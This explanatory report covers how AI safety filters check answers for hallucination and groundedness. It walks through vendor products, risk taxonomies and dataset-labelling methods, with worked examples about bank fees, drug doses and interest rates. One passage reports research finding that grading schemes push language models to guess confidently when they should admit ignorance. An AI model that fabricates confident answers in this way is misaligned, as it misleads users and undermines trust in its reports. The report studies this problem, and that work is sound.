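# Hallucination detection as a harm category in AI safety filters

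## Safety filters, hallucination and groundedness

A safety filter is software that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs while the system runs and can flag, block or change them. Vendors usually sell it as a "guardrail". Developers built most early filters for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to catch toxic or dangerous content. Since 2023, some filters have also checked whether the documents an answer is supposed to be based on support it. The large cloud companies' products have included this check since 2024.

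### One question, from input to delivery

Amazon Web Services' *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024) demonstrates the company's filter, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, with the example of a bank's chatbot. A customer asks the chatbot what the transaction charge on a credit card is, but the bank's fee list doesn't include it. The list has five entries: nothing to open a checking account, $10 a month to keep it, 1% on international transfers, nothing on domestic ones, and 23.99% on late credit card payments.

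According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filter first checks the customer's question against every policy the bank has configured, running the checks in parallel to shorten the wait. Many of these policies target a harm category, a named class of content or behaviour, such as violence or hate, that the operator has set the filter to detect. If the question triggers a policy, the customer gets a message that the bank wrote in advance, and the system discards the language model's output. The credit card question is harmless and goes through.

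The verdict often comes from a guard model, a second language model trained for the job. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes one from IBM that outputs "Yes" or "No" for a given risk, along with a score for how probable the risk is. Mozilla.ai's glossary for guardrail software, *Taxonomy*, separates filters that return only a verdict from those that also return a score.

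Next, the application searches the bank's documents for passages relevant to the question and puts them into the model's prompt so that the model can answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Without it, a chatbot has only what the model learned in training, which will not include one bank's current fees.

The model then writes its answer. In AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the sample answer to this question is that the transaction charge is 23.99%. The bank does charge that rate, but only to customers who pay late.

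The filter checks the output and finds no hate or violence. A grounding checker, a model or procedure that scores how well a source supports an answer, compares the answer with the fee list, which is the grounding source. AWS's checker gives the answer one score for grounding and another for relevance to the question, and the bank sets a threshold for each, below which the filter flags the answer. In the demonstration, the grounding threshold was 0.85. The credit card answer scored lower, so the filter replaced it with the blocked message.

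A high score indicates a better answer in AWS's product but a greater risk in IBM's, so raising the threshold makes AWS's filter stricter and a risk-scoring filter like IBM's more lenient. If the answer had passed both of AWS's thresholds, the application would have received it unchanged. This happened in AWS's demonstration with a question about checking account fees that the list does cover. The filter also stopped an answer because it didn't address the question. The customer had asked about transaction charges on a checking account, and the model correctly stated the monthly fee instead.

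### Hallucination, groundedness and factuality

The credit card answer is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Researchers disagree about whether to judge such statements against the facts or against the information the model was given. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible statements that are incorrect. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, would reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in its context. Under the *HalluLens* definition, if a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games and names Tokyo, its answer is incorrect but not a hallucination.

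Vendors have mostly not taken sides. When Microsoft announced its own check, it defined hallucinations as confident outputs that "misalign with common sense or lack grounding data". The check tests only for lack of grounding, by comparing an answer with source material that the customer supplies.

That narrower property is groundedness. An answer is grounded if a given source text supports its claims, and factual if its claims are true, whatever the source contains. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) illustrates the difference with a source text that gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and a model that answers 1998. The answer is true but ungrounded, so a grounding checker that works perfectly will flag it. If the model had repeated 2001, the answer would have been grounded but false, and the checker would have passed it.

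The bank's filter can therefore be no better than its fee list. If the bank raised its monthly fee last week and nobody updated the document, the chatbot will quote the old fee and still get a high grounding score. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* advises customers to keep their grounding sources accurate and current, which leaves factuality up to whoever maintains the documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also distinguishes grounding from factuality, with separate tests for grounding in a supplied document and for facts that the model must recall unaided.

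### Why a model invents things with the documents in front of it

RAG reduces invention, which is why many developers adopted it, but does not stop it. Padhi and colleagues point to retrieved text that is irrelevant or that contradicts itself. A subtler failure occurs when the text is on topic but does not contain the answer. In the credit card example, the fee list mentions credit cards and charges, and the model answered 23.99% even though the list did not contain the answer.

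In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question as having sufficient context if a plausible answer to it can be drawn from the supplied text. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the right answer, and the text may even be wrong. The team checked a language model against 115 examples labelled by people, found that it agreed on 93%, and then used it to apply the test to questions from three standard datasets. In one dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning, 55.4% lacked sufficient context.

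The strongest models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered well when the context was sufficient. When it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Smaller models invented answers or declined even when the context was sufficient, so better retrieval would have fixed only part of the problem.

With insufficient context, leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, partly from what they had learned in training. This complicates building a filter, because those answers are useful to the customer but many of them would justifiably fail a strict grounding check.

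Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to the way developers train and grade them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model tuned to do well on such tests therefore learns to guess.

More recent models still fabricate answers about documents they are given. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers 35 open-weight models (models anyone can download) as of the end of 2025. With about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of documents in the prompt, the best model fabricated answers 3.19% of the time, and only 5 of the 26 models tested at that length stayed below 10%. These figures use the randomness setting that produced the fewest fabrications for each model, so ordinary users should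 expect higher rates. Some models that were very good at finding information in the documents still fabricated answers at high rates.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can flag an acceptable answer (a false flag) or let a bad one through (a missed violation). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. For example, a bank that requires a higher grounding score will miss fewer invented fees but block more answers that state fees correctly.

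How much either mistake matters depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are violations. One example is a hypothetical checker that catches 80% of violations and passes 90% of acceptable answers, run on 10,000 answers at two base rates.

| | Base rate 3% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 300 | 3,000 |
| Caught | 240 | 2,400 |
| Missed | 60 | 600 |
| False flags | 970 | 700 |
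| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 77% |
| Plain accuracy | 89.7% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Both columns use the same checker, but at the lower base rate, four out of five flagged answers have nothing wrong with them. A bank that blocks every flagged answer will therefore mostly block good ones.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this. At a base rate of 3%, a filter that never flags anything scores 97%, higher than the working checker. Balanced accuracy averages the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable answers passed. The working checker scores (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%, while the filter that never flags anything scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing.

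Unlike both of those measures, AUC (area under the curve) does not require a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a checker scores a random violation as riskier than a random acceptable answer, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the scores carry no information, and 1 means that every violation scores as riskier than every acceptable answer. Padhi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.871 for Granite Guardian on benchmarks of harmful content and 0.854 on benchmarks of RAG hallucination. The second figure means that the model correctly ranks a random pair of unsupported and supported answers about 85 times in 100. AUC alone is not enough to estimate how many false flags a bank would see on a given day, because that also depends on the bank's threshold and base rate.

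### When grounding checks joined safety products

Grouping hallucination checks with safety filters is slightly older than the cloud products that made it common. NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit for putting checks around a language model, on 25 April 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots*, 2023). Cohen's launch post for NVIDIA, *Right on Track*, put both accurate information and the filtering of unwanted language under the heading "safety guardrails". The toolkit's technical paper, *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), followed later that year and also groups fact-checking and hallucination checks with moderation checks under the label of safety. The fact-checking component reached 80% accuracy on a test set split evenly between grounded and ungrounded answers, so its balanced accuracy was also 80%.

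Microsoft came next with Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service that had been open to the public since May 2023 as a detector of offensive or risky material. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* dates the public preview of groundedness detection to March 2024. The exact date was probably 28 March, when Zarfati (2024), *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, described another tool from the same launch. In mid-2026, Microsoft's overview of guardrails still marked groundedness as a preview feature and listed it in the same table of risks as hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence.

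Amazon Bedrock Guardrails became generally available in April 2024 with four safeguards: content filters, denied topics, word filters and filters for sensitive information. On 10 July 2024 AWS added the grounding check from the bank example and called it the "fifth safeguard".

IBM announced its Granite Guardian models on 21 October 2024 (IBM, 2024), though they are often dated to December 2024, when the paper came out. At launch, they already checked groundedness alongside social bias, hate, profanity and violence. IBM trained a single family of guard models to detect both harmful content and ungrounded answers, whereas Microsoft and Amazon had each added a separate groundedness check to an existing service.

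By the end of 2024, a company could buy protection against abusive text and invented fees as one product, with one settings page and often the same message displayed when either was blocked. A filter can usually recognise a slur from the text alone, but it needs an accurate fee list from the bank to tell whether 23.99% is the right charge. The question is what changes when one layer checks for both toxicity and factual support.

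## Where risk taxonomies place factual error

A filter can only report the categories that someone has defined for it, so what counts as a violation depends largely on the chosen risk taxonomy (a published list of risk categories with definitions). Some current taxonomies list factual error as a separate category, others omit it, and two papers from 2026 split it across three labels.

Two wrong answers show the differences. The first comes from IBM's guide to its Granite Guardian models. According to the source text, Andy Warhol's film *Eat* was first shown on July 16, 1964, but the answer gives December 24, 1922, the birth date of Jonas Mekas, who showed the film. In the second, which is hypothetical, a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the dose in the hospital's own leaflet. Both answers contradict the document they should be based on, but only the overdose could kill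 someone.

### Groundedness and confabulation as listed risks

IBM's guide puts violence, profanity, social bias and sexual content in a group called harm. It puts groundedness, which covers claims "not supported by or contradicted by the provided context", in a separate group called hallucination risks in RAG.

IBM calls an unsupported answer a risk, not a harm. The output doesn't show this distinction, because the model answers "yes" or "no" for every criterion. The film date gets a "yes", and the overdose would too. So does another of IBM's examples, in which a model calls a software tool and fills in a field named "video_id" where the tool expects "aweme_id". An operator who wants to treat the overdose differently has to write a custom criterion, which the model accepts, though IBM warns that custom criteria need testing.

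The US standards body NIST prefers the word "confabulation". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI, lists it as one of 12 risks, along with hateful content, data privacy and environmental impacts. Confabulation is confidently stated but false content "by which users may be misled or deceived". A longer description also includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the system's earlier statements. The category therefore covers both factuality and groundedness. In the earlier example about Google's founding, both the true answer that contradicted its source and the false answer that matched it would count.

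The film date and the overdose are also both confabulations. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. An organisation can therefore rank the overdose higher, but it has to estimate both quantities itself, and NIST acknowledges that the downstream impact of confabulation is difficult to estimate.

The 12 entries also overlap because NIST names each risk after an outcome, an object or a source. A confabulated claim that spreads widely also belongs under "information integrity", and under "human-AI configuration" if people believed it because they trusted the system too much.

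NIST published AI 600-1 in July 2024. In mid-2026 it was still the only generative AI profile on the *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, although NIST was revising the framework itself.

### Hazard lists without hallucination

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes a list of hazards that several guard models follow. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the 12 hazards on the list, and hallucination is not one of them. Five of the 12 are physical, such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and five are nonphysical, such as hate, privacy and defamation. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice, are "contextual", which means testers can leave them out where they do not matter.

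The criteria for an earlier version may explain the omission. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) prioritised hazards that are widely recognised as illegal or that pose heightened risks to society or individuals. Hallucination would have been an awkward fit as a single category, because an error that leads to an overdose meets these criteria but a wrong film date does not.

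Under AILuminate, the film date is not a violation. The overdose comes under specialized advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral matters. Such advice is acceptable if it includes a disclaimer, such as a warning that it may be inaccurate or a suggestion to consult a professional. The people who label the answers are explicitly told not to evaluate accuracy. An answer recommending the overdose therefore passes if it adds that the patient should check with a doctor, while one that gives the correct dose without a disclaimer fails.

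This rule is easy to apply because anyone can see whether an answer contains a disclaimer, whereas judging a dose takes a pharmacist or a reference book. But the verdict then depends on the answer's subject, not on whether the answer is correct.

Llama Guard, Meta's family of free guard models, has a similar list. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 3, which again include defamation and specialized advice but not hallucination. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a copy of the model's documentation, 13 come from an MLCommons taxonomy, and Meta added one for the abuse of code-running tools.

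The two lists differ on elections. DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which reproduces the documentation for the next version, defines a category for "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including when, where and how to vote. AILuminate treats voting information as specialized advice, so a disclaimer is enough. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier whose seven categories, derived from AILuminate, exclude elections and disinformation because the corresponding AILuminate hazard "remains unstable".

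### Defamation already depends on facts

The defamation category already requires safety filters to judge whether some statements are true. In AILuminate, an answer is defamatory if it is "both verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person". Damaging information that appears to be true is acceptable.

A statement that a named mayor went to prison for accepting bribes may be an accurate news report or a damaging invention, depending on the name. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone, because the evidence is in court records. Whoever judges the answer also has to know whether the person is alive. False and damaging claims are acceptable about fictional characters and about people who have been dead for at least 25 years. Mekas, who died in 2019, is in neither group but isn't living either, so the definition doesn't cover him.

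Hate, which AILuminate defines as demeaning or dehumanising people on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics, rarely needs such outside evidence.

MLCommons automates most of its verdicts with a panel of language models that receive the user's prompt and the answer. To decide whether a claim about a mayor is false, the panel would have to rely on what its models learned in training. Retrieval is meant to make up for this same weakness in chatbots.

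Later projects have nevertheless kept the category. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, repeats the "verifiably false" wording almost exactly. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* merges defamation with hate, so one label covers both a question about language and a question about facts.

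The defamation category is narrower than a hallucination category because it requires a likely injury to a particular person as well as a falsehood. Defamation law also requires both, with more elaborate tests. Llama Guard's elections category is narrow too, since it covers only errors about how elections work, where the damage is easy to identify. Each category covers one consequential kind of factual error and leaves out the others.

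### Separating the cause, the failure and the injury

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposes a different structure for classifying the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. It criticises flat lists for mixing causes with effects. For example, such lists often put prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an agent will read) next to unauthorised access, which is one of its possible effects.

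The paper therefore gives each incident three labels: the source of the risk, the agent's failure mode and the real-world harm. Hallucination is one of the sources, classed as an internal failure of the model. Giving "inaccurate, misleading, or unverified information" is a failure mode, which ranges from minor inaccuracies to high-stakes misinformation in fields such as medicine and law. The harms include physical, financial and reputational harm, as well as "functional and opportunity harm", which covers poor performance that wastes resources or leads to flawed conclusions.

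The film date and the overdose have the same source and failure mode, but the overdose causes physical harm, while the film date causes functional harm at most.

The label for an error's source is also useful. *AgentDoG* has a separate label for incorrect or outdated information that an agent picks up from its surroundings, such as a bank's old fee list. If the incident had that label, the bank would know to correct the document rather than change the model.

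Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same scheme to build *ATBench*, a test made up of 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, 497 of them unsafe. Each unsafe record is labelled with one of 8 sources, one of 14 failure modes and one of 10 harms, and "no harm" is not an option. Anyone labelling the film-date error must therefore first decide whether a harmless error is unsafe, because the three labels don't cover that question.

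The detailed labels are also hard to get right. Five reviewers audited the whole set and corrected 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts but 165 detailed labels, about one in nine. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly classified 73.7% of the records as safe or unsafe, but identified the right harm in only 30.2% of the unsafe ones. The best score for harm was 40.6%, from a small guard model from the *AgentDoG* project. Stronger general models have appeared since, and a single answer should be easier to label than a record that averages nine turns. Even so, only the harm label distinguishes the overdose from the film date, and every model tested got that label wrong for most of the unsafe records.

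The table applies each scheme to the two errors and to a correct dose, assuming that neither dose comes with a disclaimer.

| Scheme | Wrong film date | Overdose | Correct dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Granite Guardian | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | No violation |
| NIST's AI 600-1 | Confabulation | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| AILuminate, from Ghosh and colleagues | No violation | Specialized advice | Specialized advice |
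| Meta's Llama Guard | No violation | Specialized advice | Specialized advice |
| *AgentDoG* and ATBench | Inaccurate information, functional harm if any | Inaccurate information, physical harm | Safe |

IBM's and NIST's categories separate right answers from wrong ones but not dangerous errors from trivial ones. AILuminate and Llama Guard separate the overdose error from the film date error, but only because the first is about medicine, so they treat the correct dose the same way. Only the three-label scheme makes both distinctions.

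### Whether to call error a harm

The argument for treating factual error as a harm starts with the injuries it can cause. NIST gives the hypothetical example of a confabulated summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and people have already gone to court over false statements by AI systems. A hospital filter that blocked swearing but allowed a recommendation for an overdose would miss the more serious danger to patients. This is a good argument for a category of dangerous errors, but a weaker one for a category that also includes trivial errors, such as a wrong film date.

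Filters have never been limited to content that usually causes injury. Most swearing injures no one, and IBM's harm group even includes evasiveness, which means declining to engage without a good reason. Factual error can therefore belong in a filter even if most errors injure no one, which is probably true but hard to prove because even the overall impact of confabulation is so difficult to estimate. Error is unusual in how widely its severity varies. If the same flag can mean a wrong film date or a lethal drug dose, the operator can't tell from it how urgently to respond.

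Severity also depends on the reader. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that hallucination taxonomies define every category by comparing a text with a reference, such as a source document or the known facts. That comparison leaves out the reader, whose response determines whether harm follows. A cautiously worded mistake that someone notices gets the same label as a confident one that someone acts on. A nurse would probably recognize the overdose as a mistake at once, but a patient alone at home might take the pills.

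Müller and colleagues offer a questionnaire that measures how readers perceive chatbots' answers. In sessions designed to provoke hallucinations, 193 people rated answers on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for how easily they could verify the sources and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. The team did not check whether the answers were true and has not yet compared the ratings with any objective measure of hallucination, so the study cannot show which errors do damage. The paper's argument about the reader doesn't depend on these ratings, because earlier experiments it cites found that people rely too much on wrong answers when the wording is confident.

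The same argument applies to much of what filters already block. Instructions for building a weapon hurt nobody until somebody follows them. Ghosh and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing harm, hazard and risk, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. They say their taxonomy was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm. In these terms, both the weapon instructions and the overdose are hazards even if nobody reads them. The reader's response affects the risk, which a filter can only estimate from what its operator knows about the audience.

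Calling errors hazards, risks or failure modes also helps with the complaint that "harm" loses its meaning if it covers every mistake, because errors stay on the list without being called harms. If a company reports that its filter stopped 500 harms last month, these could be 500 threats or 500 wrong dates. NIST notes that harm presumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse. A patient who would otherwise have followed the leaflet is clearly worse off after an overdose, but it is much less clear what a film fan has lost. The guard model Guardian-as-an-Advisor restricts the term more bluntly, by labelling honesty problems harmless.

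Other arguments for classifying factual error as a harm are administrative. A company that treats error as one more category can use its existing filter, with the same settings, logs and staff. Listing error as a risk may also get managers to attend to mistakes they would otherwise leave to a product team. These benefits come from the shared system and the entry on the risk list, and don't require calling error a harm.

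Factual error can also be classified under existing risks. The OCC (2026), the regulator of US national banks, tells its examiners not to treat AI as a distinct risk category, because AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. It suggests classifying uses of AI by factors such as their potential consequences, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under this approach, a chatbot that invents a fee is a compliance or operational problem, and its seriousness depends on the consequences for customers who believe the chatbot.

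Vendors that add a separate hallucination category also lose some of the benefits of a common standard. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* argues for standard taxonomies because they make verdicts comparable across systems. MLCommons has no definition of hallucination, so each of these vendors has to write its own, and a "yes" from one product may not mean the same as a "yes" from another.

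A single operator may do better to name the errors that matter to it. Granite Guardian accepts custom criteria, and Meta lets users rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions. The hospital could define a violation as any dose that differs from the one in its leaflet. A checker that had the leaflet and applied this definition correctly would flag the overdose, with or without a disclaimer, and pass both the correct dose and the wrong film date.

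## What counts as ground truth for toxicity and for groundedness

A groundedness checker can use a hospital's leaflet to check whether a stated dose is right, but it might reverse its verdict on the same sentence if given another hospital's leaflet. A toxicity filter's verdict on swearing would be the same with either leaflet. This difference affects how developers label examples for the two checks and how those labels go wrong.

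### What each label depends on

A toxicity label, either "violation" or "acceptable", depends on the text, the conversation around it and the policy in force. The conversation matters because "yes, go ahead" is harmless after a question about repainting a kitchen but not after one about suicide. The policy matters because a games company may allow swearing that a school forbids.

A groundedness label is a different function, G(answer, question, source). It includes the question because, without it, a short answer such as "4%" is not a claim.

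Suppose a customer asks a chatbot what interest rate a bank's easy-access savings account pays, and the chatbot says 4%. The answer is grounded if the source is the bank's January rate sheet, which lists 4%, but ungrounded if the source is the June sheet, which lists 3.5%. The toxicity label is "acceptable" in both cases because it doesn't depend on the rate sheet.

A toxicity label can change with the policy, just as a groundedness label can change with the source. But an operator may keep one policy for months and reuse the labels collected under it, whereas the source can change with every question. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a collection of groundedness datasets called LLM-AggreFact, left out a dataset of biographies because the people who labelled its claims might have consulted different articles from the ones a model would retrieve. Some of their labels looked wrong for the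 retrieved articles.

### How IBM labelled Granite Guardian's training data

For the harm examples, Padhi and colleagues took opening prompts from a dataset Anthropic had published for training harmless assistants. They paired each prompt with a response from one of three language models to make 7,000 pairs. Three people independently labelled every pair, marking the prompt and the response as safe or unsafe and choosing a category such as bias, violence or profanity. The guidelines had a one-line definition and an example for each category, plus a catch-all for anything "unsafe by common-sense".

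Agreement between the labellers ranged from 0.670 for jailbreaking in responses (attempts to manipulate an AI system into producing forbidden content) to 0.894 for unethical behaviour in prompts. The results table doesn't name the statistic, so comparing these figures with other datasets' is risky. Agreement on jailbreaking may have been low because labellers had to judge the writer's intent, which is harder to identify than swearing.

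In a later round, the team ran an early version of the model on new examples and sent people 1,000 that were hard for it to classify.

All 18 people in the paper's annotator table lived in the United States, so any three labellers might all miss a slur used mainly in another country. Their agreement still has some authority, because whether a remark is demeaning depends largely on how people take it. Agreement has no such authority over whether a claim is grounded in its source. If a rate sheet lists 3.5%, the claim that the account pays 4% is ungrounded even if three people agree with it.

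For groundedness, the team mostly generated labels instead of collecting them. It used two question-answering datasets, HotPotQA and SQuAD v2, which contain passages, questions and correct answers. It also used MNLI and SNLI, two datasets on entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. The team used the correct answers from the question-answering datasets as grounded examples. To get ungrounded ones, it gave a language model the document, the question and the correct answer, and told it to write a wrong answer using material from the document.

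One example in the instructions is a question about the nationality of the folk singer Peggy Seeger. The document describes her as American and says she lived in Britain for more than 30 years. The correct answer is "American", and the suggested wrong answer is "British". The document doesn't support "British", but it doesn't rule out a second nationality either.

This method is cheap, but the label records what the model was supposed to write, which may differ from what it wrote. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) points out that a model told to write an error may produce a correct answer, which is then labeled as an error. Answers labeled correct can also contain accidental errors if a model wrote them.

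Deliberate errors are also easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained the same small language model separately on three datasets and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request. It was 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on the team's own TRIVIA+, where models had made errors without being asked to. HaluEval is larger and half of its answers are wrong, both of which help a detector, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap. *MiniCheck* excluded HaluEval from its collection because the dataset's errors were unnatural.

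The finished model's "Yes" or "No" looks the same whether it learned the category from people's judgements or from another model's deliberate mistakes.

### Four answers about an interest rate

Suppose the January rate sheet lists 4% for the easy-access account and 5% for a one-year bond. In June the bank cuts the easy-access rate to 3.5% and keeps the bond rate the same, but nobody updates the chatbot's copy of the sheet. In July, the chatbot could give four kinds of answer: true and grounded, true but ungrounded, false but grounded, or false and ungrounded.

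| Answer in July | True? | Grounded in the January sheet? | Verdict of a perfect grounding checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-year bond pays 5% | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| The easy-access account pays 3.5% | Yes | No | Flag |
| The easy-access account pays 4% | No | Yes | Pass |
| The easy-access account pays 6% | No | No | Flag |

The problem is in the two middle rows, where the filter blocks the correct rate and delivers the old one. The chatbot might have picked up the correct rate from the customer's message. If the sheet were dated, a checker that reasoned about time might detect that a January document cannot establish what the rate is in July.

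An audit of medical answers gives some idea of how often these cases arise. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 rejections by a checker that compared claims with European cardiology guidelines.

- In 284 cases, the claim contradicted the guidelines.
- In 235, the claim was consistent with the guidelines and the checker was wrong.
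- In 50, an outside source confirmed the claim and nothing in the guidelines directly contradicted it. These belong in the table's second row.
- The other 37 were mismatches between versions of the guidelines, the same kind of problem as the old rate sheet.

The 606 cases include many repeats and fall into 160 groups of matching claims, so the proportions could differ in another set of questions. Because the audit covered only rejected claims, it could not count false claims that matched an outdated guideline and passed.

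Checking truth directly would avoid the problem of a stale source, but it is expensive. Annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) verified claims from scratch, at about $7.50 each. Two more people then relabelled 50 of them, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. However, these two received the passage that the original annotators had used for each claim, so their task was closer to judging groundedness. Their agreement doesn't show that the original annotators had found the right passage.

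### Accuracy and support in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, show how far truth and groundedness can diverge in a widely used product. Oumi, an AI startup, tested them in late 2025 and early 2026 at the request of The New York Times. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered correctly, then used its own grounding checker to judge whether the cited text supported each claim.

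Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews from the newer version, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 model. About 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited text did not support. The cited text supported 67% of all individual claims.

Not all of the 52% belong in the table's row for true but ungrounded answers, because Oumi judged correctness only for the question asked but checked support for every claim. An overview could therefore count as correct despite containing a false detail, or as unsupported because of a true one.

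On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across two versions, accuracy rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3. The share of overviews that were correct but contained an unsupported claim also rose, from 37% to 56%. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, presents these last two figures as shares of the correct answers. Oumi's chart gives them as shares of all 158, so the shares of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%. On either reading, the newer version's answers were harder to verify from their citations, even though more of them were correct.

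Oumi could not see everything Gemini had read, so it assumed the model had worked from the passages it cited. A claim that came from elsewhere on the same page would therefore count as unsupported. This could overstate how often Gemini made things up, though a reader who checked only the cited passages would still not find the claim. Oumi also tested its grounding checker by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found few mistakes, but the sample was small.

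Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second objection is a good reason not to apply these percentages to all searches, but it doesn't explain why accuracy and support moved in opposite directions on the same questions.

The Times article also describes a grounded falsehood that somebody planted. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a hot dog eating championship that never took place, listing himself first among the contestants. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. A grounding checker that used his post as its source would have classified Google's answer as grounded.

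### How much an answer may add to its source

The bank's fee list from the earlier example gives a monthly charge of $10. If the chatbot says the account costs $120 a year, the figure follows from the list but doesn't appear in it. Whether the answer counts as grounded depends on how much inference the checker allows.

Amazon offers two settings for this. The default, the Classic tier, lowers the grounding score for any information that the source doesn't state, "including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing". The Standard tier supports answers that include reasoning. AWS warns that the same answer can score differently in the two tiers and advises customers to retest their thresholds before switching. The $120 answer could therefore fail in one tier and pass in the other.

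So the groundedness function needs a fourth input, G(answer, question, source, rule), where the rule sets how much an answer may add to the source. Groundedness then depends on a policy, as toxicity does, though the source still limits which answers any sensible rule could accept.

Dataset builders also have to choose a rule. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict one. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention them, the claim counts as a hallucination even though it may be true. *RAGTruth* tags such claims so that developers with a more lenient rule can treat them differently, and it has another tag for answers that turn a blank field into a "no". *RAGBench* (2024), which took its labels from OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, treats every partly supported sentence as a hallucination.

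In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that most datasets leave the rule for groundedness vague, so annotators apply it differently. In one of their examples, a document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters. Readers who know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket will find the summary supported, and others will not.

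Their solution is to give such sentences a category of their own. If D is the document, E is outside knowledge, s is a sentence and ⊨ means "entails", the main categories are as follows:

- **Supported:** D ⊨ s.
- **Contradicting:** D ⊨ ¬s, so the document entails that the sentence is false.
- **Out-dependent:** D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.
- **Fabricated:** D does not contradict s, and even D and E together do not entail it.

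On average across the models tested, about 9% of summary sentences were out-dependent. For comparison, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. A model's measured error rate can therefore depend heavily on how a dataset treats out-dependent sentences.

These definitions assume that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other, so they don't cover the stale rate sheet. If D gives the easy-access rate as 4% and E gives it as 3.5%, combining them produces a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so the combination would also "support" a rate of 6%.

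### When sources disagree

Retrieval can also give the chatbot both rate sheets at once. A checker that requires only one supporting passage would then pass both 4% and 3.5%, while one that rejects any contradicted answer would fail both. Using the newest document would give the right result, but only if the checker had the documents' dates.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second rule in the first stage of its checker, which splits the source into overlapping chunks and compares a claim with each. One contradicting chunk outweighs any number of supporting ones. A second stage then checks the whole source for surrounding text that resolves the conflict, such as a statement in the June sheet that it replaces the January one. AWS's filter judges the answer against all the customer's sources combined, but its guide to the grounding check gives no rule for which source prevails.

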